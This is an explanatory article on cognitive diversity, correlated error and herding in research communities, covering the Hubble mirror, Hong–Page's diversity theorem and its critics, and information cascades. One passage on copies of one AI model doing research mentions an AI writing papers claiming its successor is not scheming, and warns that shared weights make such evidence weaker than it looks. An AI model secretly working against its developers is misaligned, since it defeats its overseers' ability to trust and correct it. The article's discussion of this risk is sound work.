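# Cognitive diversity and correlated error in research communities

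## Finding answers and catching errors

Cognitive diversity is variation in how people, or computer systems, represent a problem and look for answers to it. It is different from demographic diversity. Two chemists of the same age, sex and nationality can think about a reaction quite differently, and a demographically mixed group from one laboratory may all think about it in the same way. Philosophers of science, economists and statisticians study cognitive diversity because a research community often does better than its members, partly, it seems, because the members try different things and get different things wrong. Correlated errors, which occur together more often than the separate error rates would produce by chance, undermine that advantage. If five researchers make the same mistake, their agreement looks just like agreement on the truth. Recent work extends the subject to AI systems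 that do research, often as many running copies of a single program.

### The Hubble mirror

The Hubble Space Telescope went into orbit in April 1990 with a main mirror of the wrong shape. The contractor, the Perkin-Elmer Corporation, had made the mirror by repeatedly reflecting light off the surface to find where its shape departed from the plan, then polishing there. The test relied on a reflective null corrector, an assembly of two small mirrors and a lens that served as the template for the curve. Investigators measured this device in 1990, still assembled as the factory had left it, and found its lens 1.3 millimetres out of place. That displacement accounts in detail for the blurred images, according to NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990). The polishers had matched the mirror to the faulty template, leaving an error in the finished surface ten times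 the tolerance.

Perkin-Elmer then verified the mirror with the same null corrector. If a hundred more technicians had each taken a reading through it, averaging their readings would have reduced the errors caused by vibration and unsteady hands. But the corrector's misplaced lens would have affected every reading alike, so the staff would have become more confident in the mirror even though its error remained.

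Two other instruments gave a different answer. One, which mimicked the reflection from a perfect mirror, showed the fault in the null corrector. The other, a null corrector that used only lenses, showed the fault in the mirror. Staff discounted both results because they believed these instruments were the flawed ones. Perkin-Elmer therefore had evidence from instruments with different sources of error but did not act on it, which is a separate failing from never having collected such evidence.

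Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, measured the first failing in an experiment with a language model. The model wrote reports on invented documents, and Bara combined them using a rule that treats each report as an independent observation and produces an estimate with a margin of uncertainty. The true value fell inside the margin 94 per cent of the time with one report on a document, but 26 per cent of the time with 32 reports on the same document, because the margin had become far too narrow. When Bara kept the number of reports fixed and raised the number of separate sources from one to sixteen, this overconfidence disappeared.

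Bara gives the example of three analysts who all expect a firm to default. In one version, the first has read the audited accounts, the second has payment data from the banks, and the third has interviewed suppliers. In the other, all three have read the same credit-rating report and written it up in different words. A head count gives three in both cases, but the useful figure is the effective number of votes, meaning how many independent judges would provide as much information as the panel does. In the second version, it may be close to one. Reading the reports more closely may not reveal the difference, since identical reports can come from one source or from several. Bara proved that no rule based only on the reports can in general distinguish repetition from corroboration.

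### Search and checking

Research communities use diversity to find answers and to catch errors, and these two jobs place different demands on it. In search, which means generating and improving candidate answers, one success among many attempts can be enough. If twenty teams are looking for a catalyst and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of finding one, the probability that at least one team succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If all twenty try the same approach, and it either works for all of them or for none, the probability stays at 5 per cent however many teams join. Herding, or choosing a hypothesis or method because others have chosen it, moves a community towards the second situation, so that it explores less than its size suggests.

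In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue for varied teams of AI agents largely because of how such teams search for answers. They say a varied group covers more of the possible answers and is slower to abandon unfashionable ones. Its members can also build on each other's progress. Rosalind Franklin's X-ray data revealed constraints on the structure of DNA, and James Watson and Francis Crick, who had other theoretical tools, developed a double-helix model that met them. These arguments come from models and histories of human groups, so they apply to AI agents only to the extent that the agents approach problems differently.

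Checking means deciding whether a candidate is right. A false claim gets through when every checker accepts it, so at least one checker must be right where the others are wrong, and, as the Perkin-Elmer case shows, somebody must listen to that checker. Search also depends on checking, because a success that nobody can recognise is of little use. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes a partly automated screening of 700 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, which flagged 212 candidate solutions. Grading 200 of these identified 63 as correct and only 13 as meaningful, and most of those 13 were rediscoveries of known results.

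A research community can be good at finding answers and bad at catching errors, or the reverse. Twenty teams may try twenty different designs but evaluate them all on the same badly calibrated instrument. A field where everyone pursues a single hypothesis searches narrowly, but its members may test that hypothesis by methods so different that no single fault could mislead them all.

### Two checkers and their errors

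An example with two checkers, A and B, and 1,000 false claims shows how shared mistakes affect checking. A wrongly accepts 10 per cent of the claims and B wrongly accepts 5 per cent, the error rates used in an example in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026). These rates determine the totals in the table below, but not the inner cells. In each inner cell, the first number applies if the errors are independent, and the second if they overlap as much as the totals allow.

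| | B accepts (wrong) | B rejects (right) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts (wrong) | 5 or 50 | 95 or 50 | 100 |
| A rejects (right) | 45 or 0 | 855 or 900 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The top left cell counts false agreements, in which both checkers accept the same false claim. This number can rise from 5 to 50 without either checker becoming less accurate. If the errors are independent, A objects to 45 of the 50 false claims that B lets through. With the largest possible overlap, A objects to none of them.

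The error correlation, ρ, measures where a pair of checkers falls between these cases. Each checker scores 1 on a claim it gets wrong and 0 on a claim it gets right, and ρ is the correlation between the two lists of scores. In this example, ρ is 0 for independent errors and about 0.69 for the largest overlap. It cannot reach 1 because A makes mistakes that B does not. Even a ρ of 0.3 gives about 25 false agreements, five times as many as expected by chance.

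Gorbett and colleagues point out that a more diverse checker may also be less accurate, and the loss of accuracy can outweigh the benefit of a lower correlation. If A's replacement makes errors wholly independent of B's but wrongly accepts 30 per cent of false claims, the new pair lets through 15 false claims in 1,000. A and B would have let through about 12 with a ρ of 0.1.

The table contains only false claims because, on a mixture of true and false claims, two competent checkers agree most of the time by responding to the truth, which is welcome. A second opinion is valuable when the checkers are conditionally independent, meaning that once the truth is fixed, one checker's result doesn't help predict the other's. If A has accepted a false claim, B should be no more likely to accept it than any other false claim.

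### Independent of what?

People who never confer are not necessarily independent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. Voters in separate booths cannot influence one another's votes, but they may have heard the same witnesses, learned the same concepts and sat in the same hot room. Shared causes like these make errors cluster. If one juror errs, it is more likely that the evidence was misleading, and so more likely that the other jurors err too.

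*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) analyses a case in which jurors learn about the crime only through a shared body of evidence. Their votes can be independent given that evidence but still dependent given only the truth. A larger jury then reads the evidence more consistently, but its reading will be consistently wrong if the evidence is misleading. *Independent opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) distinguishes four notions of independent opinion; which one applies depends on how people interact and what has shaped their beliefs. Calling two results independent therefore means little unless one names the source of error in question. Two laboratories with separate staff and samples can still make the same error if they use a contaminated reagent from the same supplier.

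Researchers may also have learned from the same textbook. In 1921 the zoologist Theophilus Painter concluded that human cells contain 48 chromosomes, although he noted two years later that his best cells showed only 46. According to *History and evolution of cytogenetics*, at least 40 studies confirmed his figure over the next 33 years, until Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan showed in 1956 that the number is 46. *A History of the Discovery of Random X Chromosome Inactivation* describes one of the later confirmations, by Tao-Chiuh Hsu in 1952. Hsu counted 48 chromosomes in all four skin cells he examined. Of 124 spleen cells, he counted 48 in 91 and 46 in only 11.

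Those researchers shared at least two sources of error that could explain the result. They knew what number to expect, which matters when a cell is ambiguous, and they worked with preparations in which chromosomes were hard to tell apart. It is now difficult to say how much each contributed. During the same work, Hsu accidentally found that a treatment with dilute fluid spread the chromosomes out, which removed the second source of error. An independent replication is a repeat of a study that does not share the sources of error that could have produced the first result. Another count by the old method, by someone who expected 48, would have shared both and added little.

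### Copies of one model

AI systems have something close to a literal shared textbook. A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer adjusts by training on enormous quantities of text. When a user or another program supplies a prompt, the weights give a probability for each possible next piece of text, a sampling procedure picks one, usually with some randomness, and the process repeats. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that the output depends on both the weights and the sampling procedure.

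An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own prompt, memory and random sampling. Instances of the same model have different histories but share one set of weights. A model family is a group of models that come from one developer or are built on one base model. Its members may share much of their training, but they are not copies of one another.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured how much instances of the same model differ. They gave two models a series of cases, including transcripts of Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out who has a hidden role. For each case, they sampled several separate chains of reasoning and asked repeatedly for a probability after each one. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the chains of reasoning. Even so, answers that followed one chain usually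 helped to predict answers that followed another. This is evidence that instances are similar, but not that they share errors, since two instances can also agree because both have read the case correctly.

Whether an error comes from a model's weights or its history affects how likely a second instance is to catch it. A slip caused by an unlucky random draw may well disappear when a second instance repeats the work. But every copy shares any false assumption that training built into the weights, and a new prompt may or may not keep that assumption from affecting the answer.

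Laboratories now run such copies in large numbers as researchers. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which 936 AI agents, about two-thirds of them running on Anthropic's Claude models, wrote studies and reviewed one another's. (An agent is a language model that can use tools and works in a loop with little supervision.) Gusev and Bernal Neira ran thousands of agents on subscriptions costing 800 dollars a month, and within weeks had material for 45 papers. They required every result to be reviewed by a fresh agent that had no memory of the work. Such a reviewer is independent of the author's notes and of the path that led to the conclusion, but if both agents run on the same model, they share the same weights, and Gusev and Bernal Neira acknowledge that the reviewer "can share the blind spots" of the agent under review. They had models from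 one company check work by models from another, which they expect to reduce the problem without removing it.

AI systems with the same weights may propose a claim, design its test and review the outcome. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that produces ten papers, each with evidence that its successor is not scheming (secretly working against its developers). The ten papers may provide less support than their number suggests, because their uncertainties may have common sources in the system's weights and training data, the biases of the human reviewers, and the methods that all ten papers use.

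One way to catch errors that models share is to use an outside check, a test whose result does not depend on the judgment of the models under examination. This can be an experiment or a proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof. In September 2026, about ten thousand agents running an internal OpenAI model took 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with a smooth external force, can break down in finite time. Translating the proof into the checking language Lean and verifying it took another 17 hours. Nobody has to trust the model's reasoning about the verified steps, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended, because Lean cannot check that.

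A checking program can also be faulty, as the null corrector was. In Gusev and Bernal Neira's runs, agents built a program to certify bounds on the solutions of optimisation problems, and reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 test cases. A later audit, also by agents, found that the program had been accepting steps it should have rejected. After repairs, 188 of the old results passed. None of the bounds turned out to be false, and the agents found the fault before any person had looked at the work. The runs combined models from two companies, so it is unclear whether copies of the model that wrote the program would have caught the fault.

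## The Hong–Page result on diverse groups and its critics

The best-known formal argument for cognitive diversity is about how groups search for solutions. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, imagined an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants for a team that will work on a hard problem. All the applicants are capable, scoring between 60 and 90 per cent. The organisation can hire either the 20 highest scorers or 20 applicants at random. Hong and Page described conditions under which the random team does better, and summed up the finding as "diversity trumps ability".

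Hong and Page model a problem solver as having a perspective, a way of representing the possible solutions, and a heuristic, a rule for getting from one solution to others worth trying. Two engineers may represent the same engine differently, or represent it the same way but try different changes. The model leaves open whether such differences correlate with demographic ones, and Hong and Page warn that demographically mixed groups often have more conflict and more trouble communicating.

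### A search on a ring

Hong and Page's main evidence is a computer simulation. It places 2,000 possible solutions on a ring and gives each an independent random value between 0 and 100. All the agents see the ring in the same way and differ only in their heuristics. A heuristic is an ordered set of three different step sizes, each between 1 and 12. An agent with the heuristic (1, 4, 11) checks one point ahead and moves there if the value is higher. It then does the same four points ahead of its current position, then eleven, then one again, and stops when none of the three steps leads to a higher value. This stopping point is a local optimum for that agent and may not be the highest point on the ring.

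Agents in a group take turns searching. The first searches until it is stuck, the next starts from that point, and the turns continue around the group until no agent can improve on the result. A group can therefore get stuck only where all its members are stuck, and the rest of the argument depends on this fact.

With steps of up to 12, there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible heuristics. Hong and Page scored each one by the average value it reached from all 2,000 starting points. They then put the ten best in one group and a random ten in another, and scored the groups in the same way. The table gives averages over 50 trials, along with results for larger groups and longer steps. The diversity figures are the share of positions in which two heuristics have different numbers, averaged over all pairs in a group.

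| | Score of best agents | Score of random agents | Diversity of best agents | Diversity of random agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, steps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 | 71% | 91% |
| 20 agents, steps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 | 75% | 91% |
| 10 agents, steps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 | 74% | 94% |

The random groups won by one to two and a half points, although their members were slightly less able individually. In one run that Hong and Page report in detail, the best agent scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3. The ten best agents averaged 87.1 individually and reached 93.2 together, while the random ten averaged 85.6 and reached 94.7. Working together added about six points for the best agents and nine for the random ones, and this three-point difference more than made up for the random agents' 1.5-point deficit in individual ability. It might not have done so if individual ability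 had varied more widely.

### A ring small enough to check by hand

A ring of eight points shows how one agent gets another out of a dead end.

| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 50 | 90 | 40 | 30 | 100 | 10 | 20 | 60 |

Let each agent have two step sizes, neither larger than 3. That allows six agents.

| Agent | Points where it stops | Average score over the eight starts |
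|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2, 5 | 93.75 |
| (2, 1) | 2, 5 | 93.75 |
| (3, 1) | 3, 5, 8 | 87.5 |
| (1, 3) | 3, 5, 8 | 82.5 |
| (2, 3) | 1, 4, 5 | 78.75 |
| (3, 2) | 1, 4, 5 | 78.75 |

The agent (1, 2) starts at point 8, which is worth 60. It first checks one step ahead and stays put, because point 1 is worth only 50. It then checks two steps ahead and moves to point 2, which is worth 90. It stops there because points 3 and 4 are both worth less. The agent (1, 3) never leaves point 8, because points 1 and 3 are both worth less than 60. But the two agents can reach the highest value, 100 at point 5, by taking turns, each starting where the other stopped. If (1, 3) goes first, it stays at point 8, and (1, 2) then moves to point 2. From there, (1, 3) can move three steps ahead to point 5.

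The two highest scorers, (1, 2) and (2, 1), use the same steps in a different order, so they get stuck in the same places and still average 93.75 as a pair. Of the 15 possible pairs, 12 have all three step sizes between them, and each of those 12 reaches the top from every start. These include (1, 3) with (2, 3), each of which scores lower alone than either of the best two. A random pair averages about 97.

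### The theorem and its clones

Hong and Page added a theorem to explain the logic of the simulation. Here an agent is simply a function φ, which takes each starting point x to the point φ(x) where that agent's search ends. V(x) is the value of a point, and a single point x* has the highest value. The theorem has four assumptions:

- An agent never ends lower than it started, and a second search from its stopping point takes it no further. In symbols, V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x) and φ(φ(x)) = φ(x).
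- The problem is difficult, in that every agent fails to reach x* from at least one start.
- The agents are diverse, in that at every point other than x* at least one agent in the pool moves.
- One agent has a higher average score than any other.

Both groups are drawn at random from the pool, with replacement, and every agent has some chance of being picked at each draw. The first group consists of N₁ draws. The second consists of the best N₁ agents from a larger number of draws, N. According to the theorem, with probability one, there are values of N₁ and N for which the first group outperforms the second.

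The first half of the proof shows that a large enough random group almost certainly reaches the top from any start. Let m be the probability of drawing the least likely agent on each draw. At any point short of the top, each draw has at least probability m of producing someone who can move on, so the chance that n draws produce nobody is at most (1 − m)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. Since there are finitely many such points, a large enough group almost certainly includes someone who can move on from each of them.

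In the second half, N grows until the single best agent has been drawn at least N₁ times, so the N₁ best agents are all copies of it. A second copy starts where the first stopped and cannot move, so the group scores exactly what one copy scores alone. That score is below the maximum by the difficulty assumption.

The eight-point ring meets these assumptions. Since (1, 2) and (2, 1) stop at the same point from every start, they count as one agent under the theorem, and that agent is the unique best. Suppose all six heuristics are equally likely to be drawn each time. Ten randomly drawn agents lack one of the three step sizes only if they all use the same two, which happens once in 19,683 times. Among 100 agents drawn, about 33 will be (1, 2) or (2, 1), so the best ten will almost certainly be ten copies of one agent. The random ten score 100 and the best ten score 93.75.

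In the limit, the theorem compares identical copies of one agent with a group of different agents. Hong and Page acknowledge this and call the identical members an artefact of the finite version they chose to present. They report that in a more general version the best agents become similar but not necessarily identical.

The ten best agents in the simulation are not clones, since each has a different heuristic, but they can be very similar. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the simulation with groups of nine and listed the best heuristics on ten rings. On the first ring, all nine contained the steps 4 and 12, and together they used only five of the twelve step sizes, while nine random heuristics would use about eleven. Several differed only in the order of their steps, so the nine heuristics contained just three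 distinct sets of numbers. Order does not affect where an agent can get stuck, so the nine agents had only three different sets of places where they could get stuck.

### Errors, triviality and armies of clones

A decade after the paper appeared, the mathematician Thompson criticized nearly every part of it in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). Thompson first showed that the theorem is false as Hong and Page stated it. They took their diversity assumption to mean that some agent can always improve on a dead end, but it requires only that some agent can move, possibly to a point of equal value. In Thompson's counterexample, two points tie for the second-highest value. One agent moves from one to the other, another agent moves back, and no agent can reach the highest-valued point from either. Requiring all points to have different values closes this gap in the theorem. According to Grim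 and colleagues, Page's 2015 reply showed that the gap is easy to work around, and Page had already added a sufficient assumption in a 2007 book.

Hong and Page's second slip was to write that there will be a unique best agent if all values differ and every start is equally likely. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, constructed a family of counterexamples. For instance, suppose four points have the values 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1. One agent stays at the two lowest points and goes from the third to the top. Another goes from the two lowest points to the third and stays there. Both average 0.625, and together they always reach the top, so no group can beat this pair of best agents. Such an exact tie requires a coincidence of values, but Romaniega adds that nobody can measure real people's ability exactly, so several people may effectively share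 first place.

Both errors can be repaired, but Thompson's charge of triviality is harder to answer. The diversity assumption implies that the whole pool working together always reaches the top, provided all the values differ. The difficulty assumption implies that the best agent alone does not always reach it. The pool therefore beats the best agent, and any number of copies of that agent. Romaniega proves a version of the theorem this way, without clones or random draws. On this account, the probabilistic part of the theorem only guarantees that the random group contains enough of the pool and that the other group contains many copies of a single agent.

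Grim and colleagues answer that the simulation is the core of the paper and the theorem only a partial explanation of it. They also cite a 2017 reply by Daniel Kuehn, which they take to show that Thompson's other criticisms do little damage to the way political theorists use the result. (Those theorists have used it to argue for democracy over rule by experts. Holman, Berger and colleagues, in *Diversity and Democracy*, criticise that use.)

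Though trivial, the theorem corrects the common assumption that the best team for a task must consist of the best individuals, as it does in a relay race. In *Comments on “Expertise versus Diversity across Epistemic Landscapes”*, Mayo-Wilson says that Hong and Page refute this as a conceptual truth. He conjectures that a random selection of professional basketball players in 2003 would have beaten five clones of Kobe Bryant, the best player of the time, because the random players would have passed the ball and at least one of them would have defended. The correction is useful, though one good example would be enough to make it. Page went much further in his book. Thompson quotes him as saying that the claim is true "just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true", and that an employer picking two hundred people from thousands should keep the theorem in mind and seek out difference.

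The theorem cannot support advice of that kind, and Thompson explains why with a die. Each face stands for one of six agents. Fifty throws will almost certainly turn up all six, while in 10,000 throws the best agent will come up far more than fifty times. So fifty agents from the first series outperform the best fifty from the second, which are all copies of the best agent. The comparison involves only six distinct agents. To apply it to hiring, an employer would need six applicants, a great many identical copies of each, and at least fifty posts to fill. Romaniega makes a related complaint about the hiring example with which Hong and Page began. They said that their main result addressed the choice between 20 top scorers and 20 random applicants, but the theorem compares one top scorer with a group large enough to beat that person. Only the simulation compares a group of different high performers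 with a random group.

The theorem also assumes that copies of a problem solver add nothing to each other's work. Thompson remarks that ten copies of a house-painting algorithm will paint the same wall ten times, which ten people are unlikely to do. Romaniega imagines turning one Terence Tao into a hundred to work on a hard mathematics problem. Under the theorem's assumptions, the other ninety-nine add nothing, but real ones would presumably divide up the work, or at least take over when the first got tired. Copies of one AI model fit the assumption better than people do, although random sampling can still lead them to different approaches.

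Thompson also showed that the theorem does not apply to the simulation it was meant to explain. On a ring of 2,000 points, an agent with steps of up to 20 can leave the second-highest point only if the highest is one of the next 20, which is true of about one random ring in a hundred. On all the others, every agent in the pool gets stuck there, which violates the theorem's diversity assumption. Points where every agent gets stuck also help explain why the random groups scored around 95 and not 100. Grim and colleagues accept that the simulation relaxes the theorem's conditions, but they still found that random groups usually beat groups of the best agents. Across 1,000 random rings, the random groups averaged 94.82 and the groups of the best agents 92.53, and the random group won 97.6 per cent of the time.

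### Randomness or coverage

Thompson also reproduced the simulation and accepted that the random groups won, but disputed the cause. For groups of ten agents on one ring, Thompson counted the positions in which each pair's heuristics differed and added up the counts for all 45 pairs. The ten best agents had a total of 120 and a sample random group 131, out of a possible 135. If this difference explained the random groups' success, groups with the full 135 should do better still. Thompson built several, and every one did worse than the median of 200 random groups. Thompson argued that the simulation instead showed what computer scientists had known for decades, that randomness often improves an algorithm. Thompson added that the quantity called "diversity" counts disagreements, so one could equally call it "hostility" and conclude that hostility trumps ability.

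Hong and Page's measure of diversity can miss similarities between heuristics because it compares them position by position. It counts (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different although they contain the same numbers. On the eight-point ring, (1, 2) and (2, 1) have the highest possible diversity but get stuck at the same points, while (1, 2) and (1, 3) have half as much diversity and never get stuck at the same point below the maximum. The measure can also overstate the diversity of a large group. The ten heuristics (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4) and so on up to (10, 1, 2) differ from each other in every position, yet they use only ten of the twenty available step sizes, while ten random heuristics would use about sixteen.

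Grim and colleagues therefore measured coverage, the extent to which a group's heuristics include all the available step sizes. They used a deterministic rule to build groups with as much coverage as possible, and these groups clearly outperformed the random ones. They also cite a 2019 paper in which their coauthor Singer argues that developments in complexity research leave Thompson's appeal to randomness unsupported, and that, by some measures of diversity, diverse groups clearly outperform random ones.

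This seems to answer the randomness objection, since removing randomness should have hurt performance if randomness were the cause. Unlike "hostility", coverage also has a mechanism, because each additional step size gives a group one more way out of a dead end. But coverage is easy to define on a ring because all the step sizes can be listed, and nobody has an equivalent list for cancer research. Mayo-Wilson also objects that the model draws its heuristics from the whole range of possible ones, while people with similar education and training probably use only a small part of that range. A random sample of such people could therefore be much less diverse than a random sample of heuristics.

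### When skill carries over to the next problem

The best agents on a random ring are not experts in the ordinary sense. A real expert on the fuel efficiency of cars should be able to judge next year's models as well as this year's. But a heuristic that does well on one random ring has no particular advantage on the next, because the value of each point is unrelated to the values around it. When Grim and colleagues looked at the nine best agents on each of 100 random rings, every step size from 1 to 12 turned up about equally often. They suggest calling these agents "luckiest" rather than "best".

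To make room for expertise, they smoothed the ring by giving random values only to points some distance apart and joining these with straight slopes, so that neighbouring solutions have similar values. The smoothing factor is the average distance between the random points. With even a little smoothing, an agent's score on one ring began to predict its score on another of the same kind, and certain step sizes became generally useful. At a smoothing factor of 5, nearly all of the best agents had both 1 and 12 among their three step sizes. A step of 1 climbs any slope to its top, and a step of 12 gives the best chance of crossing a valley. A step of 2 had by then almost disappeared, since an agent with a step of 1 hardly needs it and may overshoot a narrow peak with it.

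With steps of up to 12, the random groups kept their advantage up to a smoothing factor of about 4. Beyond that, the groups of the best agents did better by a small but consistent margin (0.760 against 0.756 at a smoothing factor of 6). So the original result held mainly on rings where individual success was a matter of luck, and it tended to reverse once success reflected transferable skill.

Random groups regain their advantage, however, when agents can take longer steps. At a smoothing factor of 8, random groups overtook the best agents again when the longest step was 24. As a very rough rule, they win when the longest step is at least three times the smoothing factor. If step sizes represent the methods available in a field, a diverse team has more to offer when there are many methods relative to the regularity of the problem, while a field with a few well-understood methods would do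 better to pick the people who use them best.

The way a group works together also matters. Grim and colleagues replaced the relay with a tournament, in which all the members search from the same point at once and the best point anyone finds becomes everyone's next start. This favoured the random groups and removed much of the advantage that the best agents had on smooth rings. Hong and Page had reported that their findings did not seem to depend on whether agents worked in turn or simultaneously, which may be true of random rings but is not true of smooth ones. Larger groups also favoured random agents, and smaller groups favoured the best ones. Teams that mixed the two kinds of agent did better in many respects than teams of either kind alone. This is perhaps the paper's most practical finding, though it too comes from a model in which agents search a ring of numbers.

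### The opposite theorem

Romaniega then proved a theorem with the reverse conclusion, "ability trumps diversity". It has the same general form as Hong and Page's theorem but does not require clones. The main change is that agents can disagree, so one may undo what another has just done. This can leave the group deadlocked, whereas Hong and Page's groups always stop at a point that every member accepts.

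Two groups compete under these rules. In the ability group, every member keeps or improves the solution it receives. In some situations all the members know the right answer and give it, and in the rest a single agent supplies the distinct solutions. The diversity group has a member with a different suggestion for almost every situation, but it gives up the smallest possible amount of ability, so its members might sometimes make a solution worse. That small loss is enough for the ability group to do better at reaching the best solution.

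Romaniega offers this theorem to show how far the conclusion follows from the choice of assumptions, not as a discovery about society, and it serves that purpose well. Hong and Page assume that no agent ever leaves a solution worse than it was, so, as Mayo-Wilson points out, an additional member can never harm a group in their models. This may not hold for real research groups. If a member can do harm, an unusual way of thinking can harm a group as well as help it, and the balance depends on how often the unusual suggestions are bad and whether the other members can reject them.

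Neither theorem helps much in deciding which assumptions suit a real research group. *The Diversity-Ability Trade-Off in Scientific Problem Solving* (2022) calls the model's problem-solving task impoverished and offers a version in which ability means more. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates the ring model and a second Hong–Page model, which uses binary strings. It concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

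### Where the result holds

Within the model, random groups have the advantage when there are many heuristics to draw on and the problem is rugged, meaning that small changes to a solution can greatly change its value. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* attributes this advantage to the tendency of diverse groups to explore more possible solutions and the tendency of experts to resemble one another. How much the experts resemble one another depends on how an organisation picks them. An employer who deliberately chose able people with different methods would avoid the problem, and Hong and Page say that an ideal group would be both able and diverse.

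The result also requires that each member be reasonably capable and able to continue a colleague's work. The simulated agents can do this without difficulty because they all represent the ring in the same way. Hong and Page note that people with different perspectives may have trouble understanding each other's solutions, and they leave communication and learning out of the model. A research director who wanted to apply the result would have to know how rugged the problem was before anyone had explored it. Mayo-Wilson compares this to choosing explorers for the American West in the eighteenth century, when the need for expert climbers depended on mountains that no European had yet mapped.

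The result concerns search and shows nothing about whether a diverse group is better at rejecting false claims, because every agent in the model reads the same, correct value at each point and nobody has an error to catch. When the readings are wrong, better search can lead to a worse solution, as the eight-point ring shows. If a faulty instrument gives every agent a reading of 110 at point 7, whose true value is 20, any pair that has all three step sizes finishes at point 7 from every start. The two agents with the best individual scores, if (1, 2) goes first, finish there from only five of the eight starts. From the other three they get stuck at point 2, whose true value is 90. Their average true value is therefore about 46, compared with 20 for the pair that searches better.

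## How researchers come to pursue the same hypothesis

In Hong and Page's model, each agent keeps the same heuristic throughout, so the agents cannot become more alike. Real researchers choose what to work on, and they can see what their colleagues have chosen and found. This can lead sensible people to pursue the same hypothesis, sometimes a wrong one, even if none of them is lazy or afraid to dissent.

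### Following earlier choices

An information cascade occurs when people choose in turn and it becomes rational for them to copy earlier choices regardless of their own evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how easily this happens. Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model of herd behaviour the same year.

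Suppose researchers enter a field one at a time, and each must choose between methods A and B. A is better, but at the start the two look equally good. Each researcher has some private evidence, such as an unpublished pilot study, that points to the better method two times in three. Everyone can see what earlier researchers chose but not their evidence. Anyone who finds the methods equally promising tosses a coin.

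The first researcher follows their own evidence, so their choice reveals it. The second makes the same choice if their evidence agrees with the first researcher's. If the two pieces of evidence conflict, they cancel out, and the second researcher tosses a coin.

| Evidence of the first two researchers | Probability | What they choose |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 4/9 | Both A |
| First right, second wrong | 2/9 | Both A, or one each, with equal probability |
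| First wrong, second right | 2/9 | Both B, or one each, with equal probability |
| Both wrong | 1/9 | Both B |

In total, both choose A with probability 5/9, both choose B with probability 2/9, and they split with probability 2/9. After a split, the two choices cancel out and the third researcher is in the same position as the first.

Suppose the first two researchers both chose A, and the third researcher's evidence favours B. The first choice puts the odds at 2 to 1 in favour of A. The second choice adds less, because it may have come from a coin toss. The second researcher would have chosen A with probability 5/6 if A were better and 2/3 if B were better, which raises the odds to 5 to 2. The third researcher's own evidence halves them to 5 to 4, which still favours A. The third researcher would therefore choose A whatever their evidence favoured, so the choice reveals nothing about that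 evidence. The fourth researcher starts from the same odds of 5 to 2, and so does everyone after that.

Cascades on A and B start in the ratio 5 to 2, so the field wrongly settles on B with probability 2/7, or about 29 per cent, however many people follow. One researcher working alone would be wrong 33 per cent of the time. A majority of three independent researchers would be wrong 26 per cent of the time, so a vote among three is more reliable than a cascade of a thousand. If only a hundred or so of those thousand had shared their evidence, the majority would have been wrong less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

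The agreement is also fragile, because the odds favouring A stay at 5 to 2 however many people join. One published result pointing to B, no stronger than a private pilot study, lowers them to 5 to 4, and the next researcher whose own evidence favours B will then choose B. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that when private evidence is right three times in four and there are no public results, the correct cascade is under way by the thousandth person in 81 per cent of cases. With an average of ten public results along the way, the figure is 98 per cent.

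Having experts in the group does not necessarily help. If the best-informed person chooses first, everyone else does best to copy that choice, and the group uses only one person's evidence. The group might do better if the least informed chose first, although Bikhchandani and colleagues found it hard to see how that order would arise on its own.

Surgeons performed tonsillectomies on millions of children without controlled studies to support the operation. In the late 1960s and the 1970s it was six times as common in New England as in Sweden. In 1938 some English regions had half the national rate and others had three times the national rate, and the only explanation anyone could find was a difference in medical opinion. This pattern at most suggests that doctors copied their neighbours, because it could also arise if doctors in the same area had learned from the same teachers.

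In laboratory experiments, groups of volunteers waste information much as the theory of information cascades predicts, according to *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), a survey by the philosopher Kevin Zollman. Individuals follow the theory less closely. Some stick to their own evidence when they ought to copy others, which helps those who come later. But people also give too much weight to choices made late in a cascade, which increases the waste.

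A wrong cascade cannot last forever if someone may eventually get evidence strong enough to outweigh any number of earlier choices. Science sometimes produces such evidence, and researchers can see each other's published results as well as each other's choices. So the model probably fits best when researchers are deciding what to work on and their reasons are still hunches and unpublished data.

### Sharing the same bad luck

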